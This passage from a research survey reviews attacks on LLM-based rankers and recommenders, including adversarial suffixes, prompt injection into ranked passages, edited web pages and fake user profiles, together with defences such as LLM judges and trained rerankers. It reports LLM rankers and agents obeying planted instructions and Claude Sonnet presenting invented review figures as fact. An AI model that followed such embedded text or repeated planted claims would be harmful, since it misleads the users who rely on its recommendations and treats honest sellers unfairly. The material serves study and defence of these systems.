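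| Method | What the attacker uses | Gain, Llama | Moved to first place, Llama | Gain, GPT-4o-mini | Gain, cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS (30 targets only) | Weights | 0.013 | 0% | −0.002 | 0.015 |
| RAF | Weights | 0.026 | 6% | 0.013 | 0.046 |
| StealthRank | Weights | 0.031 | 10% | 0.034 | 0.115 |
| Zero-Shot | One request to an LLM | 0.053 | 7% | 0.053 | 0.135 |
| LLM Guidance (adds a summary for LLM readers) | Rewriting | 0.079 | 15% | 0.079 | 0.288 |
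| Authoritative tone | Rewriting | 0.083 | 9% | 0.048 | 0.051 |
| Statistics | Rewriting | 0.090 | 10% | 0.048 | −0.029 |
| Citations | Rewriting | 0.098 | 12% | 0.070 | 0.004 |
| Quotes | Rewriting | 0.105 | 15% | 0.071 | −0.103 |
| Content Improvement (all styles combined) | Rewriting | 0.125 | 22% | 0.082 | 0.122 |
| TAP | Queries to the ranker | 0.179 | 24% | 0.096 | 0.129 |

These effects are modest. In a list of ten, TAP's average gain of 0.179 is about 1.6 places, while the best weight-based suffix gains less than a third of a place. Gains also varied widely between datasets. TAP gained 0.32 on one collection of products, but no method gained more than 0.07 on another.

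The methods came in a similar order on all four LLM rankers, but the cross-encoder favoured different texts. Adding quotations raised products on every LLM ranker and lowered them on the cross-encoder, perhaps because the quotations made the description less similar to the query. The LLM Guidance style did best on the cross-encoder because its added summary repeats the type of product the shopper asked for.

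### Why access to the weights did not help

The gradient used to optimise a suffix depends on the rest of the prompt, including the platform's instructions, the wording of the query and the layout of the list. The suffixes in these tests had been tuned for different prompts, because Nimase and colleagues assumed that a seller who had the weights would still not know the shop's prompt. RAF, for example, tunes its suffix to make the model begin its answer in a particular data format. An argument for buying a blender means the same in any prompt, but a string tuned to one prompt may have no effect in another.

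TAP did not face this obstacle because it tested its suffixes on the ranker with the prompt used in the final evaluation, so its advantage over the weight-based methods comes at least partly from having access to the right prompt. Comparing TAP with Zero-Shot better isolates the value of feedback, because the same LLM wrote the suffixes for both methods. Testing the suffixes on the ranker raised the gain from 0.053 to 0.179. TAP also used less computing power, about 300 GPU hours against about 400 for RAF and 430 for StealthRank, so extra computing power doesn't explain its lead over them.

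Nimase and colleagues did not optimise a suffix on the prompt they used for evaluation, so access to the model's weights might still help an attacker who knows the prompt. The ranking of the methods also depends somewhat on how the results are averaged. The table counts each dataset equally. If each target counts equally instead, RAF's gain rises from 0.026 to 0.097, above Zero-Shot and LLM Guidance but still below TAP and the other five rewriting styles. TAP's lead over Content Improvement was not statistically significant after correction for the large number of comparisons.

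The evaluation script affected the measured gain more than most of the differences between methods did. Nimase and colleagues took suffixes produced by StealthRank's published code and scored the same texts with both StealthRank's own script and the shared procedure. The average gain was 0.25 with StealthRank's script and 0.05 with the shared procedure. On one dataset, it fell from 0.43 to 0.03.

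The original script wrapped the prompt in a format meant for the older Llama 2 model, and it laid out the products and worded the query differently from the shared procedure. The shared procedure also took the median over ten orders. Nimase and colleagues did not change these features one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most. Gains reported in papers that use different scripts are therefore hard to compare, even when the ranker and products are the same.

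### Which models obey instructions in a document

Yin and colleagues repeated and extended earlier experiments on prompt injection. They gave each model a query with two or four passages, noted which passage it preferred, and added an instruction to one it had not chosen. They counted the attack as a success if the model then chose that passage or put it first. The table lists success rates for instructions at the end of a passage, using queries from the TREC 2019 collection.

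| Model | Pairwise, task replaced | Pairwise, relevance redefined | Setwise, task replaced | Setwise, relevance redefined | Listwise, relevance redefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 4% | 3% | 6% | 5% | No valid lists |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 3% | 73% | 71% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 8% | 87% | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96% | 95% | 90% | 96% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61% | 38% | 56% | 39% | 30% |
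| Gemma-3-27B | 99% | 71% | 95% | 91% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Larger models were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because they are better at following instructions, including ones they should ignore. This pattern was fairly regular across Google's Gemma models but not across the Qwen models, where the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the task-replacing instruction in 99.9% of pairwise tests. Listwise ranking was the safest format on average, but it gave the largest models little protection against an instruction that redefined relevance.

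Google's Flan-T5 models resisted both kinds of instruction. They have an encoder that reads the whole input before a separate decoder writes the answer, while the other models in the table use a single network that reads and writes from left to right. Yin and colleagues suggest that the encoder-decoder design makes a command at the end of the prompt less influential. But the Flan-T5 models are also older and were trained differently, so the experiment doesn't show that the design is the cause. They failed to produce usable lists in the listwise format, with or without an attack, so they can't replace a listwise ranker as they are.

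Yin and colleagues then measured the damage to a whole ranking. They used BM25, the word-matching formula, to find candidates and had the LLM re-rank the top 100 with the setwise method. They scored the rankings by nDCG over the top ten, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant documents are nearer the top. BM25 alone scored 0.506. Re-ranking with Llama-3.3-70B raised this to 0.729, but the score fell to 0.074 when they added a task-replacing instruction to the end of every irrelevant candidate. The same attack lowered Flan-T5-XL's score from 0.695 to 0.691.

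That test shows how badly a ranking can fail, but it exaggerates what one attacker could do. The attacker would have to know which candidates were irrelevant and edit all of them, conditions that Yin and colleagues call unrealistic. The instruction's placement also mattered, contrary to what the earlier study had suggested. In the setwise format, instructions at the end of a passage did significantly more damage than those at the beginning for 14 of the 15 models. Short documents were generally easier to exploit than long ones, possibly because the instruction makes up more of the text.

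### Claims and instructions on real web pages

A newer experiment suggests that instructions may now be less useful than plain claims. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, tested two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked for recommendations such as the best restaurants in a city, saved the pages the models found on the web, and edited a stored copy of one page. They then gave the model the same pages in the same order, so any change in the recommendations beyond normal variation came from the edit.

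SIREN writes these edits using a second LLM, which proposes an edit, receives the resulting recommendations and tries again, up to 20 times. Caville and colleagues tried 23 techniques, which placed claims or instructions in a page's visible text, its link and image descriptions, or its metadata (information that describes the page to software and that visitors don't normally see).

The chosen business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials (50%). It never did when Caville and colleagues replayed the unedited pages 160 times. The 50% combines two sets of trials, however. In the first, they tried all 23 techniques on two queries with each model, and 43% of trials succeeded. In the second, they picked eight techniques that had done well and tried them on two new queries, and 69% succeeded.

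Caville and colleagues also replayed each successful edit ten times in fresh sessions. The business came first in 94% of the replays on Haiku and 58% on Sonnet. These results are not comparable with TAP's average in GEO-Bench, because Caville and colleagues count the best position reached in up to 20 attempts. They also began with pages the model had already retrieved, so they did not test whether an edited page would still appear in a live search.

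In visible text, claims and invented rankings produced an average gain of 0.96, against 0.21 for instructions. On Sonnet alone, the figures were 0.92 and 0.04. Sonnet sometimes flagged an instruction as attempted manipulation and named the page it came from, but it did not consistently do so for false claims. In Yin and colleagues' study, by contrast, most large models followed almost every instruction. Newer models may be better trained against prompt injection, but the two studies also used different documents, tasks and wording, so comparing them can't establish that training explains the difference.

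One trial, which edited a wildlife tour operator's own website, shows how the search adapted. Sonnet initially left the business out of its top three, and adding general praise earned it only an honourable mention. The attacking model then copied the form of the evidence Sonnet had cited for rivals, inventing a position on a review platform and a number of reviews, and the business rose to second place. It dropped off the list again when the claim was repeated in many links, but a more selective version brought it to first. Sonnet attributed the claim to the business when ranking it second, but presented the invented figures as fact when ranking it first.

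Caville and colleagues suggest that a recommender should give less weight to a claim on one page when independent sources do not support it. They did not test this or any other defence.

### Filters and the gain they leave

Perplexity filters catch optimised strings but miss fluent text written to manipulate rankings. In Nimase and colleagues' tests, suffixes optimised using model weights raised the perplexity of descriptions to between 1.6 and 9 times that of the originals on average, while TAP, Zero-Shot and the six strongest rewriting styles lowered it.

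Nimase and colleagues also tried a keyword filter, which looks for promotional words and phrases, and an LLM judge. They asked the judge, Qwen2.5-14B, whether a description contained content meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. It initially appeared to do very well, scoring a random TAP-edited text higher than a random original 95% of the time.

A working filter needs a cutoff, though, and one that catches more manipulation also flags more honest sellers. Nimase and colleagues set the judge to flag 6% of original descriptions, the same share as the keyword filter flagged, and measured the gain left after filtering. A flagged edit counts as a gain of zero because the original text replaces it. For example, if two edits gain 0.4 and 0.2, the average gain is 0.3, but it falls to 0.1 if the filter catches only the first.

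| Method | Gain before filtering | Edits the judge flags | Gain left, judge | Gain left, keywords | Gain left, both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StealthRank | 0.031 | 100% | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.000 |
| TAP, suffixes by Llama | 0.179 | 60% | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| TAP, suffixes by Qwen | 0.177 | 22% | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
| Content Improvement | 0.125 | 31% | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Quotes | 0.105 | 76% | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
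| Statistics | 0.090 | 74% | 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 10% | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| LLM Guidance | 0.079 | 18% | 0.075 | 0.048 | 0.046 |

The judge flagged 31% of Content Improvement edits but removed only 14% of their gain, because most of the edits it caught had not raised the product's rank. The keyword filter did much better than the judge against these edits but worse against added statistics. Using both filters helped, but TAP still kept nearly half its gain when Qwen wrote the suffixes. The judge was the same Qwen model, so it may have flagged its own writing less often, although Nimase and colleagues did not test this.

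False flags are a considerable problem for honest sellers. If mistakes were independent, a filter that flags 6% of honest descriptions would flag at least one in nearly half of all ten-item lists. The combined filter, which flags 10%, would do so in about two-thirds of lists. A cutoff chosen for one shop may also be wrong for another. When Nimase and colleagues set the judge to flag 5% of originals on four datasets and applied the same cutoff to the fifth, it flagged as many as 43%.

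None of the attackers in these tests knew about the judge or tried to evade it. An attacker who could query the judge might search for text that both raises the rank and passes the filter, so the gains that remain after filtering may be larger than the table shows.

### Demoting listings that argue too hard

SCI-Defense uses an LLM judge to detect persuasion in listings. The judge scores each listing from 0 to 1 on each of five devices: appeals to authority, popularity, urgency, comparisons that disparage rivals, and a story that leads the reader to one choice. Two smaller checks look for unnatural strings and inflated relevance. The system moves a flagged listing to the bottom of the ranking and records which check caught it, so the seller can see the reason and appeal.

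Yu and colleagues combine the five scores as

S = max(weighted average, b(m)),

where m is the highest of the five scores and b(m) = 0.5 + 0.6(m − 0.65) if m is at least 0.65, and zero otherwise. The system flags a listing if S is at least 0.55. The hose review scored 0.9 for its story, 0.8 for its comparisons and zero for the rest. Its weighted average was only 0.34, but b(0.9) is 0.65, so the system flagged it. A listing with 0.6 for authority, popularity and story would have a weighted average of 0.39 and b would be zero, so it would pass. In practice, one strong device usually decides the result, and several moderate ones can escape.

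Yu and colleagues tested SCI-Defense on 1,152 texts that an LLM had revised repeatedly to improve their rank. Half imitated a chain of reasoning that ended with the target, and half imitated customer reviews. SCI-Defense caught 90% of the first kind and 96% of the second, while flagging 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. It reduced the share of targets that ended in the top three from 57% to 6.7%. It worked less well on web pages than on products, and caught only half of the reasoning texts on web pages.

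Two alternatives to SCI-Defense, paraphrasing every description and cutting it to 500 characters, were tested on a smaller set of attacks. Each also stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But paraphrasing pushed 4.0% of the honest items in the top three out of those positions, and cutting pushed out 4.5%, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense.

However, these attacks were unusually easy to spot. Their median length was 4,444 characters, against 1,240 for honest texts, and a simple length check caught 87% of the reasoning texts and 80% of the reviews, with a similar downside. When Yu and colleagues shortened the attacks to the length of honest texts, SCI-Defense still gave them higher scores than honest texts on average, but few scored above the cutoff. The shortened attacks were weaker, reaching the top three in 17.5% to 19% of cases, and the defence reduced this only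 to between 15% and 19%.

SCI-Defense also missed manipulation that did not rely on open argument. It flagged 70% of rewrites with invented quotations but only 2% to 3% of those with added statistics, a more authoritative tone or stuffed keywords. Of 51 successful rewrites of these and similar kinds, it stopped 10, while paraphrasing stopped 35. But paraphrasing also penalised more listings with harmless changes of style. Of 44 listings that reached the top three after such changes, paraphrasing pushed 30 back out, while SCI-Defense pushed out none.

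No attacker in these experiments knew the five devices. The shortened texts tested an attacker who avoids a length check. One set of texts blended persuasion in gently, and about three quarters of them got past the defence. Yu and colleagues leave a full test against an informed attacker to future work. They report that SCI-Defense already runs at TopCited.ai, a company listed among the paper's affiliations. The same small OpenAI model wrote the main attacks, ranked the listings and judged them, but replacing the judge with a larger OpenAI model gave similar results.

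### Training a reranker to prefer the original

Shield Reranker changes the ranker instead of filtering the texts. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) built it for search engines that answer questions in prose and cite their sources. A reranker chooses five of ten web pages, and an LLM writes the answer from them. The attacker rewrites one page, without changing its facts, so that the answer will cite it.

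Li and colleagues freeze the weights of a small open reranker and train a small set of added weights on two kinds of preference. The first ranks the original page above its rewritten version, and the second ranks another relevant page above the rewritten version. The second kind discourages the model from merely learning to recognise pairs of original and rewritten text.

For each page d, they compare the trained reranker with the frozen one. They turn each reranker's scores for the candidates into probabilities and define r(d) as the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. A positive r means that training has promoted the page. For a preferred page w and a rewritten page l, the loss is

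−log σ(β[r(w) − r(l)]),

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. If both pages are in the same candidate set, r(w) − r(l) is simply the change in w's score minus the change in l's. Suppose training raises the original's score by 0.5 and lowers the rewritten page's by 1.5. The difference is 2, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60. A further term penalises training for promoting one honest page more than another, which helps to preserve their original order.

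Without a defence, 45.5% of GPT-5.5's answers cited the rewritten page. Shield Reranker alone reduced this to 10.1%, and also giving the LLM a set of rules for judging sources reduced it to 5.0%. A perplexity filter was almost useless, flagging 15 of 616 rewritten pages (2.4%) and 4.5% of the honest ones.

Honest pages as a group lost few citations when Shield Reranker was the only defence. Answers cited them 98.8% as often as when no page had been rewritten, compared with 89.7% without any defence. This total doesn't measure the effect on honest site owners who used the same rewriting tools. Li and colleagues note that optimisation and manipulation use the same mechanism and differ in intent. The reranker learns to demote rewritten pages from training examples that don't include the reason for the rewriting. A clinic that used such a tool to make accurate advice clearer might therefore lose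 its place to a competitor that had not.

Li and colleagues trained the defence on three rewriting methods and tested it on those and four others. The full two-stage defence also worked against the four new methods, though less consistently on two of them. Including new methods makes the test harder, but none of the seven was designed to get past this reranker. Li and colleagues have released their code, so an attacker could train a similar reranker and test rewritten pages against it before publishing them.

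## Simulated attacks: fake user profiles in recommender systems

Attackers use fake user profiles against recommenders that learn only from behaviour, because rewriting a product's description has no effect on these systems. Researchers call this a shilling attack, after the shills who pose as satisfied customers. In simulations, researchers usually measure the attack's success by the share of real users who get the target product in their top K recommendations.

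### How one fake profile moves an item

In the earlier film example, the fake accounts already had the vector of an action fan. An account gets its vector from the items in its profile, so the attacker pairs the target with items that real users like.

Suppose a bookshop's recommender gives each reader and book two numbers, the first for thrillers and the second for romance. Ana and Ben read thrillers, and Cara reads romance. None of them has read the target, a new book with the vector (0.1, 0.1), or its rival, with the vector (0.4, 0.2). The attacker opens an account that starts at (0, 0) and buys two bestselling thrillers, each with the vector (1, 0), and then the target. Each purchase counts as a rating of 1. The update rule of Koren and colleagues applies to users' vectors too, with the roles of user and item exchanged. With a step size of 0.5, no penalty and the other vectors held fixed,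 training goes as follows:

1. The first thriller has a predicted value of 0, so the error is 1 and the account moves to (0.5, 0).
2. The second has a predicted value of 0.5, so the error is 0.5 and the account moves to (0.75, 0).
3. The target has a predicted value of 0.075, so the error is 0.925 and the target moves to (0.447, 0.1).

| Reader | Vector | Rival's score | Target's score before | Target's score after |
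|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Ben | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Cara | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The target now ranks above its rival for Ana and Ben but not for Cara. If the account had bought only the target, the account's vector would still have been (0, 0) at that point, and the target would not have moved. So the other items in the profile determine which real users the attack reaches.

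### From hand-made to optimised profiles

Early attacks built profiles by fixed rules. *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites examples from 2002 and 2005. A random profile gives the target the top rating and rates randomly chosen filler items near the system-wide average. An average profile rates each filler near that item's own average, which looks more natural but requires the attacker to know those averages. A bandwagon profile adds popular items, such as a bookshop's bestsellers, because many real users' profiles include them too. According to the survey of attacks and defences by Wang and colleagues, such profiles became detectable once defenders had worked out the pattern.

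Simple rules for building fake profiles also achieve little against current recommenders. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added 60 fake accounts to MovieLens-1M, a set of film ratings from about 6,000 people. The accounts promoted five randomly chosen films at once, and a user counted as a hit if at least one of these films reached their top 20. On BPR (Bayesian personalised ranking), which trains on pairs of items, 2.94% of users had a hit without any attack. Random profiles raised this to 2.96%, and profiles that took a tenth of their items from popular films raised it to 2.98%.

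Attackers can do better by optimising the fake data, which is the two-level problem introduced earlier. Let R be the real data, F the fake data and θ the recommender's weights. The attacker chooses F so as to

minimise L_atk(θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises L_rec(R + F; θ).

L_rec is the ordinary training loss. L_atk is low when the target item scores high for real users relative to other items. Xie and colleagues turn each user's scores into probabilities and sum −log of the target's probability over users. For example, if a user's scores for three items are 2, 1 and 0 and the target scores 0, its probability is 0.09 and that user adds 2.41 to L_atk. Raising the target's score to 1 cuts this to 1.55.

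With 60 fake accounts and 38 films in each, the number of possible choices of F has about 8,000 digits, far too many to search, so gradient-based attacks work in rounds. The attacker trains a surrogate recommender on the real and fake data, computes how each entry in F affects the attack loss, and adjusts the entries accordingly. The attacker then keeps each fake account's 38 highest entries as clicks and drops the rest. This requires a copy of the real users' behaviour, perhaps scraped from public profiles, but not the platform's model. One such method, RevAdv, raised the share of users with a hit to 3.33% on BPR.

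### Profiles that work on an unfamiliar recommender

RevAdv's profiles work best on the surrogate. Xie and colleagues used WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation, as the surrogate and found that the attack lost much of its effect on recommenders of other kinds. Their method, SharpAP, adds a third level to the problem:

minimise over F the maximum of L_atk(θ* + Δ) over all Δ no longer than ε.

Before adjusting the fake profiles each time, the attacker shifts the surrogate's weights a short distance ε in the direction that hurts the attack most, then improves the profiles against this shifted model. Suppose one set of profiles has an attack loss of 1.0 on the surrogate but 2.0 on the worst nearby model, while another has losses of 1.2 and 1.5. An attacker using an ordinary method would pick the first set, while one using SharpAP would pick the second. The name refers to the sharp rise in the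 first set's loss when the model changes slightly.

Xie and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the attack loss for the real recommender, assuming that its weights lie within ε of the surrogate's. That assumption is doubtful because rotating all user and item vectors together leaves every score unchanged, so two recommenders can produce identical lists with very different weights. The experiments are better evidence than the proof that the method transfers.

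The table gives the share of MovieLens users with a hit in the top 20. LightGCN treats users and items as points in a network and blends each one's vector with those of its neighbours. SGL and SimGCL are later methods of the same kind.

| Recommender attacked | No attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (same type as the surrogate) | 6.14% | 7.43% | 7.83% |
| BPR | 2.94% | 3.33% | 4.34% |
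| LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.91% | 6.42% |
| SGL | 1.71% | 1.96% | 2.29% |
| SimGCL | 1.52% | 2.03% | 2.34% |

SharpAP helped most where the recommender differed from the surrogate. On BPR, it raised exposure 48% above the no-attack rate, compared with 13% for RevAdv alone. In absolute terms, 60 fake accounts got one of the five films shown to about 84 more people.

The same 1% share of fake users had less effect on larger datasets. On Gowalla, a record of places that 13,149 people visited, RevAdv with SharpAP raised the hit rate on BPR from 1.45% to 1.89%. Amazon-book has 52,643 users and 91,599 books, so 1% means about 526 fake accounts. Xie and colleagues added SharpAP to five existing attacks and tried each on all five recommenders. On Amazon-book, the most successful combination raised the hit rate from 0.162% to 0.253%, an increase of fewer than 50 users.

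Obscure items were also harder to promote, although their owners have the most to gain. RevAdv with SharpAP raised the hit rate on BPR from 0.29% to 0.48% when all five films came from the least popular 80%, and from 4.67% to 7.62% when they came from the most popular 20%. Few people have rated an obscure film, and its vector tends to lie far from most users' vectors.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, tried to reduce the number of fake accounts an attack needs. On a platform with a million users, fake accounts equal to 1% of users would number 10,000, and 0.05% would be 500. Their fake profiles promote a second item, the trigger, which suits the intended audience better than the target item does. They also contain the target, so the recommender learns to associate the two. To choose the trigger, the attacker runs one round of optimisation for each candidate and picks the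 one that lowers the attack loss most.

In tests on Amazon book data with the WRMF recommender, fake accounts equal to 0.1% of users put the target item in the top 20 recommendations for 1.14% of real users, compared with 0.38% when the attack used half as many fake accounts. The closest comparable earlier attack did not get the item into any real user's top 20 at either level. But pairing the same two items in every fake profile creates a detectable pattern, so Mao and colleagues also tried putting both items in only some of the profiles, which preserved part of the effect.

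### Adding to a real user's history

An attacker who can act through a real user's account or browser may not need fake accounts. Sequential recommenders predict a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones, so a few extra clicks can change that user's recommendations even if the model isn't retrained.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, do this in two stages. They first copy the recommender by feeding it made-up histories and training a surrogate on the lists it returns. The surrogate learns to give more weight to items near the top, with the weight determined by 0.97^(j−1) for position j. This setting copied the lists best, although it gives first place only about 1.6 times as much weight as tenth. Across three recommenders and three datasets, agreement between the surrogate's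 top ten and the original's ranged from 36% to 78%.

In the second stage, the attacker chooses which items to add. Each candidate's score combines how much it should help the target, estimated from the surrogate's gradient, with how often real users choose the two together. Zhang and colleagues added ten items to histories in MovieLens and two in datasets of video games and beauty products, and report black-box success rates of 0.93 to 0.98.

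Their evidence that the additions look natural is weaker. In their example, an earlier method inserted the target film, *Montana*, three times among westerns and films from the 1930s. The new method chose mostly films from the 1990s, which suited the user's taste better, but it still inserted *Montana* twice and repeated two other films. A simple check for repeated films might catch either method.

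### The Like Trap

An attacker who cannot touch a user's history may still be able to get the user to change it. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, studied LLM agents that run social media accounts for people and like posts on their behalf. Their simulated platform scores a post p for a user u as

sim(u, p) × (1 + average similarity of p to the last five posts the user liked),

where sim(u, p) measures how closely the post matches the user's profile. Suppose an ordinary post has a similarity of 0.80 to the profile and 0.65 to the liked posts, giving it a score of 1.32. A planted post with similarities of 0.70 and 0.95 scores 1.37 and ranks higher. Before the user had liked anything, it would have lost by 0.70 to 0.80.

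The attacker exploits this with a chain of posts in five stages. Posts in the first stage match the profile closely, and each later stage moves further from it while staying close to the previous stage. When the agent likes posts from one stage, posts from the next stage score higher. The attacker publishes the whole chain at once and never adjusts it. An LLM writes the posts with features that agents tend to favour, such as a strong opening or a claim of expertise.

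The chain can lead only a limited distance from the profile. Let σ* be the profile similarity of the lowest-ranked ordinary post on the list, and σ that of the planted posts. A planted post can at most double its score, to 2σ. If ordinary posts are scattered evenly around the profile, the lowest-ranked one scores σ*(1 + σ*σ). The planted post can therefore outrank it only if σ is at least σ*/(2 − σ*²). This minimum is 0.59 when σ* is 0.80 and 0.87 when σ* is 0.95. A large platform probably has many ordinary posts close to any given profile, which would force the attacker to keep planted posts closer to it too.

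Xing and colleagues tested 50 profiles over 400 rounds, with 200 planted posts among about 2,000 ordinary ones. In each round, the platform showed the agent ten posts chosen at random from the 100 with the highest scores. Posts from the last stage first filled half of the feed after an average of 179 to 247 rounds, depending on which of six LLMs ran the agent.

Some of that drift would have happened anyway, because the simulation removes each post once the agent has liked it, leaving fewer close matches. A better measure is how many planted posts became candidates even though profile similarity alone placed them below the top 100. Between 48 and 68 of the 200 did so, and the agents liked 32 to 57 of them. Planted posts also took up a large part of the feed in a test with OpenClaw, a widely available agent program.

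The attacker in these tests knew the text of the user's profile, and the simulated platform ignored how recent or popular a post was. Xing and colleagues measured what the agents saw and liked, but did not test whether the planted posts led them to do anything harmful.

### Widening the gap between groups

Fake profiles can also make a recommender treat groups of users less equally. A competing platform might do this to damage a rival's reputation or cause it legal trouble. In *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Wang and Ge (2026) measured unfairness as the difference in recommendation quality between men and women. Their attack chooses each fake profile's items and stated gender, and learns by trial and error on a surrogate recommender which choices widen the gap.

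The largest effect on nDCG was on Last.fm, a small set of listening records from 587 people. With 60 fake profiles, LightGCN's nDCG over the top 50 fell from 0.260 to 0.233 for men and from 0.239 to 0.193 for women. The gap between men and women nearly doubled, but both groups got worse lists. On MovieLens, 180 fake profiles widened LightGCN's gap only from 0.0019 to 0.0027.

An older promotion attack, adapted to the new goal, sometimes did more damage than Wang and Ge's method. With a neural recommender on Last.fm, it widened the gap from 0.002 to 0.030, compared with 0.022 for theirs. The attacks also affected recommenders trained for fairness, though the changes on MovieLens were small. These attacks used many more fake accounts than the promotion attacks, equal to about 3% of the number of real users on MovieLens and 10% on Last.fm.

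### Real users acting together

Fans can promote a song by editing their own playlists, without creating fake accounts. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated this with a recommender that the music service Deezer had used for its customers. They trained it on nearly a million real Spotify playlists after inserting a new song into a random sample of them to imitate coordinated edits by fans.

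Each playlist gained only one song, so the attack's success depended on where that song was placed. The recommender learns which songs tend to follow others. The more effective strategy for small groups is for each fan to put the new song directly after the rarest song in the playlist. If that rare song appears in only three playlists, one insertion makes the new song one of only three that follow it. Nearly half of the tracks in the Spotify data appear only once, so there are many rare songs to target. Larger groups can also place the new song before a popular one, which targets many similar musical contexts at once.

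Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measured success by amplification, which is the share of test playlists for which the recommender suggests the song divided by the share of training playlists that contain it. Groups with as few as 60 playlists reached an amplification of up to 25, about 40 times as many recommendations as an average song gets when it appears equally often in the training data. With 0.02% of the playlists, the rare-song strategy had an average amplification of 23, while inserting the song at random or at a fixed position had no effect.

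Fans would need to know which songs are rare across the whole service. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner estimated rarity from play counts on Spotify's website. Although the counts were years newer than the playlists, a group with 1% of the playlists kept more than 85% of the amplification it would have had with perfect information. A group with 0.1% kept about half.

The recommendations stayed almost as accurate as before, and the new song displaced songs of all levels of popularity rather than harming one rival. Whether this counts as manipulation depends partly on who does it. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner present it as a way for little-known artists to reach listeners, but point out that a star's fans, or one person with many playlists, could use the same method. Detecting fake accounts would not stop a group of real fans, because their accounts and nearly all their behaviour would be genuine.

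### Finding and down-weighting fake accounts

Platforms can remove suspicious accounts before training or train the recommender in a way that limits their influence. Wang and colleagues describe three kinds of filter:

- **Supervised filters** learn from labelled examples of real and fake accounts. They depend on new attacks resembling old ones.
- **Clustering** needs no labels. It groups similar accounts and removes groups that differ markedly from the majority in size or make-up, so it depends on fake accounts resembling one another.
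- **Confidence-based filters** give each piece of data a probability of being false and remove the most suspicious. An honest user with unusual tastes may look suspicious too.

Robust training keeps the data but limits how much fake interactions can mislead the model. One approach estimates how reliable each interaction is and gives less weight to doubtful ones. Another trains several models that correct one another. A third adds information such as product text or social connections, which helps only if the attacker has not faked that as well. Adversarial training, covered in the next two sections, is also a form of robust training. PORE, covered with the proofs, gives a guarantee against a limited number of fake users.

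Xie and colleagues tested three defences on MovieLens. PCA uses the main patterns of variation among users to detect and remove fake accounts. APT adds its own fake users, designed to make the recommender more robust. PamaCF is a form of adversarial training that adjusts the size of the disturbance for each user. The table gives the share of users with a hit in the top ten.

| Recommender and attack | No defence | PCA | APT | PamaCF |
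|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR, RevAdv | 1.25% | 1.21% | 1.13% | 1.19% |
| BPR, RevAdv with SharpAP | 1.81% | 1.62% | 1.54% | 1.46% |
| LightGCN, RevAdv | 1.86% | 1.84% | 1.70% | 1.67% |
| LightGCN, RevAdv with SharpAP | 2.59% | 2.41% | 2.53% | 2.16% |

Every defence weakened SharpAP, but none reduced its effect to that of the older attack, RevAdv, with no defence in place. RevAdv had raised the hit rate on BPR by 16%, so the rate without any attack must have been about 1.08%. SharpAP added about 0.73 percentage points to that rate, and the best defence removed 0.35 points of the increase. On LightGCN, the best defence removed about 40% of the increase.

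A plot of the accounts suggests why filtering did not do better. RevAdv's fake users formed tight clusters, the pattern a clustering filter relies on, while SharpAP's were scattered among the real users. SharpAP was not designed to evade detection, and the scattering seems to be a side effect of making profiles that work on more than one model.

Other attackers try to evade detection directly. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) use an LLM-based coordinator to direct a group of fake accounts over many rounds. Some accounts explore, some behave like ordinary users, some promote the target and some stay inactive. The coordinator keeps changing these roles, so a filter that looks for one fixed pattern is poorly suited to catching the accounts. The coordinator also runs its own rough detector, which scores each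 account for extreme ratings, a high rating for the target and overlap with other fake accounts. If the platform seems to be ignoring the group's actions, the coordinator slows down or pauses. Nguyen and colleagues report that the attack promotes targets better than earlier attacks and makes standard detectors less effective.

Attacks with fewer accounts also make filtering harder because a larger share of the flagged accounts are honest. Suppose a filter catches 90% of fake accounts and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones on a platform with 100,000 accounts. If 1% are fake, it flags 900 fake accounts and 1,980 honest ones. If only 0.05% are fake, as in the smallest attacks by Mao and colleagues, it flags 45 fake accounts and 1,999 honest ones, so removing every flagged account would mostly remove real customers.

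### What a public dataset leaves out

Most of these simulations create an account by adding a row to a table. Real platforms limit how many accounts one device or internet address can register, and they check for automated behaviour, implausible timing and suspicious links between accounts. Mao and colleagues say that using fewer accounts doesn't remove any of these obstacles, and that they tested the effect of false data rather than a complete attack on a working platform.

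The simulations also simplify training. Researchers usually add all the fake data, retrain the recommender from scratch and measure the result immediately. On a working platform, the attacker doesn't know when the next training run will happen, how much old data it will use or whether the fake accounts will be removed first. New data from real users also keeps arriving and may move the target item back towards its original rank. These delays matter most to attacks that rely on feedback, such as the one by Nguyen and colleagues, because the coordinator cannot tell whether a new tactic has worked until the platform updates its lists.

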